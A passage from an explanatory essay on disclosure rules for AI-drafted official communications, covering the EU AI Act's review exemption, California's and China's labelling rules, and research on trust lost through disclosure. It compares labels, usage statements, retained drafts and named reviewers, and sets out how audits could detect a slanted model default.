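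The rule may also apply to American companies. It covers organisations outside the EU that foresee people in the EU using the output, and the Commission gives the example of posting a deep fake on the open internet. The same reasoning could extend to a report on a company's website.

### Does the exemption reward review or a signature?

The exemption requires a real review, but an office may not have to keep evidence of it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it. Signatories outside the media must have a review policy, name whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. They do not have to document the review of individual texts.

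According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives have both found the code adequate, so authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow it. An inspector checking a particular statement on the aviation tax might find a well-written policy but no evidence that anyone had read the statement. The Commission's guidelines exclude offices that have a policy but don't carry out the review, yet the code gives inspectors little help in identifying them.

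In practice, then, the exemption may require even less than a signature. An official who has to sign each statement must at least decide whether to put her name to it, while under a general policy she can deliver the statement without making any such decision.

The code's wording is also loose. Under the Act, a text is exempt from the label only if it has been reviewed and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so a text that fails either condition needs a label. The code, however, defines text that needs a label as text that fails both. A ministry is normally responsible for what it puts on its own website, so its unreviewed statements would not normally meet that definition. The Act overrides the code, but an office that read only the code could conclude that it had nothing to label.

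The exemption also changes what the label means. The code's drafters wrote that the label concerns a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. But if offices follow the rule, most labelled texts will be ones that nobody checked. Readers who don't know about the exemption may assume that a person wrote an unlabelled statement, when it could be a carefully reviewed model draft, or an unread one whose publisher broke the law.

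There is still a good argument for the exemption. Without it, labels could appear on a large share of official text, including drafts that officials had corrected line by line, and readers would soon ignore the labels. The exemption could also push a busy office to check a statement rather than admit that nobody had, but only if there is a realistic chance that someone will ask for proof that it did.

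### California and China

California's rule covers fewer texts but has no exemption for review. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2024, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 896 Signing Message* (2024). The California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) requires a state agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with a person about government services or benefits to tell the person that AI generated the message and how to contact a human employee. The AI notice must appear at the start of a letter or email, stay on screen throughout a chat, and be given at the start and end of a phone call.

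Suppose a model writes a letter telling a woman that she has lost her housing benefit, and a caseworker checks every line. In the EU, Article 50(4) does not require a label because nobody has published the letter. In California the letter needs a label and contact details, and the contact details may be more useful to her because they give her someone to question. A minister's statement on an aviation tax falls under the EU rule, but the Californian rule does not cover press releases or speeches.

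A bill introduced in February 2026 would have changed that. In April, *AB 2412* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described the bill as covering all public-facing material that agencies used AI to draft, including press releases and social media posts. The Assembly passed it by 73 votes to none on 4 May. According to CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026), the bill's author amended it on 16 June so that using AI "to assist in the drafting of a communication" would not count. Ten days later the author cancelled the bill's final committee hearing, the last step on record.

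The amendment removed most of what would have mattered for official statements. An agency could describe almost any press release as AI-assisted, since an employee normally sends it out. But the original version also had a problem, because it would have put the same notice on a release that a model wrote from a bare topic and on one in which it tidied a paragraph. The Assembly's appropriations staff expected agencies to comply largely by changing their system settings. That would work for a chatbot, but an agency can't use a setting to detect that an employee has pasted a model's paragraph into a press release.

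China makes AI services and online platforms do more of the labelling. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued labelling measures in March 2025 that took effect that September. Services must add visible labels to many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden label to the file's metadata, the information stored alongside its contents. People who post such content must declare it. Platforms check the metadata and mark a post as AI-generated if they find a hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected of being AI-generated if they detect other traces.

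The Chinese measures do not exempt text that someone has reviewed. An official who checked a model's statement before posting it would apparently still have to declare it as AI-generated, although it is unclear how much rewriting would end that duty. Copying the words into a new document does not copy the metadata, so for text the system relies heavily on people's honesty. A service may also supply unlabelled content to a user who asks for it, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months. That record could help investigators trace an official text, but readers would not see it.

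### What disclosure costs the speaker

Officials have a reason to avoid voluntary labels. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and in each one, trust fell when someone disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when told the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust fell even among people who often used AI themselves.

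Trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed its output. An official who says that a model drafted her statement but she checked it carefully may therefore lose trust for being honest about doing the right thing.

People lost even more trust when a third party exposed the AI use. Whether this makes disclosure worthwhile depends on the chance of exposure. Let d be the trust that someone loses by disclosing, e the larger amount she loses if someone exposes her, and p the chance of exposure. Hiding the AI use costs her pe on average, so it costs less than disclosing when:

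p < d/e

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust by 16 points and being caught hiding it lowers trust by 24 (the second figure is invented). Hiding it then loses less trust on average unless the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. The University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* reports that people rarely suspect AI unless someone tells them, so the chance is probably far lower for a single speech.

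The risk of exposure grows over a career. If each speech has an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure passes two-thirds after 110 speeches. An official who thinks only about the next speech will tend to hide the model's part, but one who expects to give hundreds may be better off disclosing it from the start.

Enforcement could also raise the chance of exposure. Schilke and Reimann suggest in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (The Conversation, 2025) that the threat of exposure can make people obey a mandatory disclosure policy if employers enforce it strictly with tools such as AI detectors. Ordinary detectors would also flag some people who wrote every word themselves.

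Marks that developers build into a model's output might be fairer. The AI Act requires such marks, and since 2 December 2026 it has required them even for systems that were already on the market. The EU code treats text below 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, as too short to mark reliably. The 300-word statement on an aviation tax would be long enough, though heavy rewriting could remove the mark.

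### Would voters punish a politician who disclosed?

Politicians might lose more or less trust than the professors, firms and designers in these experiments. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the loss to three impressions: that the person works in an unusual way, that they are less committed to the job, and that the work is less authentically theirs. Politicians have long used speechwriters, so delivering words someone else wrote may seem less unusual from them. Authenticity could be a bigger problem, since Suvanto and colleagues cite research in which citizens valued it in politicians more than competence or even integrity.

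However, voters are not good at recognising authenticity in a text. 404 Media reported on a study in which 948 people in Britain compared real answers from a well-known debate programme with a model's imitations of the same speakers. They rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant. A model's draft could therefore make a politician seem more genuine until she revealed where it came from.

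The closest evidence on voters' reactions comes from campaigns. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, found that people objected most to deceptive uses of AI, but that the parties responsible lost little support. Politicians may therefore lose few votes over a practice that voters dislike. There seems to be no experiment comparing a politician who discloses a model's part in a speech with one who gives the same speech without disclosing it.

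Surveys show that the public is wary of AI in parliaments. For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 to rate their support for two uses of AI from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The first was helping members of parliament make better decisions, and the second was making decisions in place of politicians.

| Average support | Britain (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
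|---|---|---|
| AI helps members decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots decide for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Almost half the British respondents gave the lowest answer even for AI helping with decisions, and nearly four in five gave it for AI making them. These figures leave out about a quarter of the original British sample, because the researchers dropped people who said "don't know" or missed a relevant question, so the public may be less decided than the averages suggest.

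General views of AI mattered more than most personal characteristics. In Britain, age, sex, education, trust, attitude to risk and ideology together explained 10% of the variation in support for AI helping MPs. Adding three questions about AI, such as whether it scared the respondent, raised this to 27%. A politician who discloses using AI may therefore get very different reactions from two voters who support the same party.

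The survey's questions were about decisions, not drafting. Someone who opposes AI advising MPs on how to vote might accept its help with a speech about a vote the MP has already decided. Others might object more to the AI-drafted speech, because they want to hear from the person they elected.

### What disclosure does for the audience

A label might be worth the harm it does to the speaker if it helped readers judge the text, but the evidence on persuasion is discouraging. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling a message as AI-generated or as a human expert's work made no difference to how persuasive it was, although most people believed the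 label.

This may be reasonable, since an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. But it means a label offers little protection against a one-sided draft. Warnings also failed to protect people who wrote with a slanted assistant, as described earlier.

A label may prompt people to check sources. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested 40 people on news articles about politics and lifestyle that carried no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed disclosure. People checked sources more often with either disclosure than with none, and most often with the detailed one.

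Forty people are too few to settle the matter, and the result for one-line labels may conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that even mild disclosures lowered trust. The increase in checking is still the most encouraging result for labels, because invented facts are among the main risks of a model's draft. But a one-line label on a statement with no sources gives readers a reason to be suspicious without giving them anything to check.

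Suvanto suggested to Chalmers University of Technology that politicians might rethink how they report their AI use because they want to keep voters' trust. The experiments suggest that the same motive could just as easily stop them from disclosing it. A disclosure rule for officials therefore has to be compulsory, or involve something that doesn't put honest officials at a disadvantage to secretive ones.

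### Four ways to disclose

| Method | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| General label | A model had a part in the text | How large a part, and whether anyone read the result |
| Statement of how the office used AI | Which tasks the model did, by the office's account | Anything the office did not notice or chose to leave out |
| Retained prompts and drafts | What people asked for, what the model supplied and what people changed | How carefully anyone thought about it |
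| Named person who vouches for reading it | Who will answer for the text | Whether a model had any part in it |

A general label is easy to apply and hard to misunderstand, but it tells readers very little. The EU code is meant to improve on this by using separate icons for AI-generated and AI-modified content. People in user tests found icons clearer and easier to notice when they included a word such as "modified". But "modified" could mean either that a model corrected the punctuation in a minister's statement or that it removed her promise to repay some families.

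A statement of use can tell readers what to check, as the tax judge Christopher McNall's note about Copilot did. A minister's office could say that a model drafted the text from her four points and that an adviser checked the figures. But readers have to trust the office's account, and a week later an aide may not remember which sentences came from the model.

Retained prompts and drafts are much stronger evidence than a label. The Bellingham chat log showed why a requirement was in the contract, which a label on the contract could not have done. Publishing every prompt would go too far, because officials need to be able to ask basic questions and try out bad ideas in private. An office can keep the records and give them only to an auditor, a court or someone with a legal right to ask for them.

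Naming someone who has read the statement addresses the failure that matters most for accountability. The statement could include a line such as "I have read this text in full, checked its facts and agree with the position it takes", followed by the name of the minister or a senior adviser. American chief executives similarly certify that they have reviewed a financial report. The line doesn't mention AI, so it probably avoids the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured. It would also apply to a human speechwriter's draft, so an office would gain nothing by hiding whether a person or AI wrote the draft.

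The obvious risk is that people sign without reading. Random checks would make that more dangerous. If an office left one statement in ten unread, an auditor who examined 20 at random would be likely to pick at least one of them:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The auditor would then have to show that nobody had read the statement, and the records would help. If the log showed that the model finished a 2,000-word statement at 9.02 and the office published it at 9.04, the person who vouched for it would have to explain how they had read it in two minutes. Without a named reader, the auditor could tell from the same log that the office had rushed, but not who was at fault.

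For ministers' statements and company letters, a named reader backed by retained records therefore seems better than a label. Labels make more sense for messages that nobody reads before they go out, such as automated replies about benefits. California's requirement to provide a human contact is also valuable there. For judgments, the judge's signature already identifies the person responsible, so records would add the most. Courts would need to protect the secrecy of deliberations, perhaps by letting only an appeal court or disciplinary body see the records.

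### Would any of them expose a slanted default?

The transport minister's office might ask a model for "300 words on an aviation tax" and get a factually correct draft that presents the tax as a climate measure and leaves out rural airports. An adviser could check every fact, meet the EU's minimum for review and publish the statement without noticing that the framing came from the model. With a label, readers would know that a model was involved, but not how its draft was slanted.

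A statement of AI use would help only if the office had noticed that the model chose the stance, and then the office could have changed the stance instead. A named person who reads the draft and declares that she agrees with its position has more reason to look for a stance the model chose. But she may accept the framing because it seems ordinary, as many people who wrote with slanted assistants did.

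Prompts and drafts are the only records that could show where the slant came from, so an office that keeps only the final text cannot tell whether it came from the minister or the model. If nothing in the prompt is about rural airports or climate, and the first draft already has the slant, it probably came from the model. If the minister asked for a climate argument in her notes, the slant was hers.

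One draft is still not enough to establish the model's default, but an auditor could send the same open request 20 times and set aside any neutral drafts. If all 20 took a side and the model was equally likely to favour or oppose the tax, at least 15 would favour it only about 2% of the time. A result that lopsided would be good evidence of a slant on that request. The auditor should also try several wordings.

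The test works only on the same version of the model with the same system prompt. An office that wants its records to be useful a year later should therefore note the model version and date for each draft, and ask its supplier to keep the matching system prompt.
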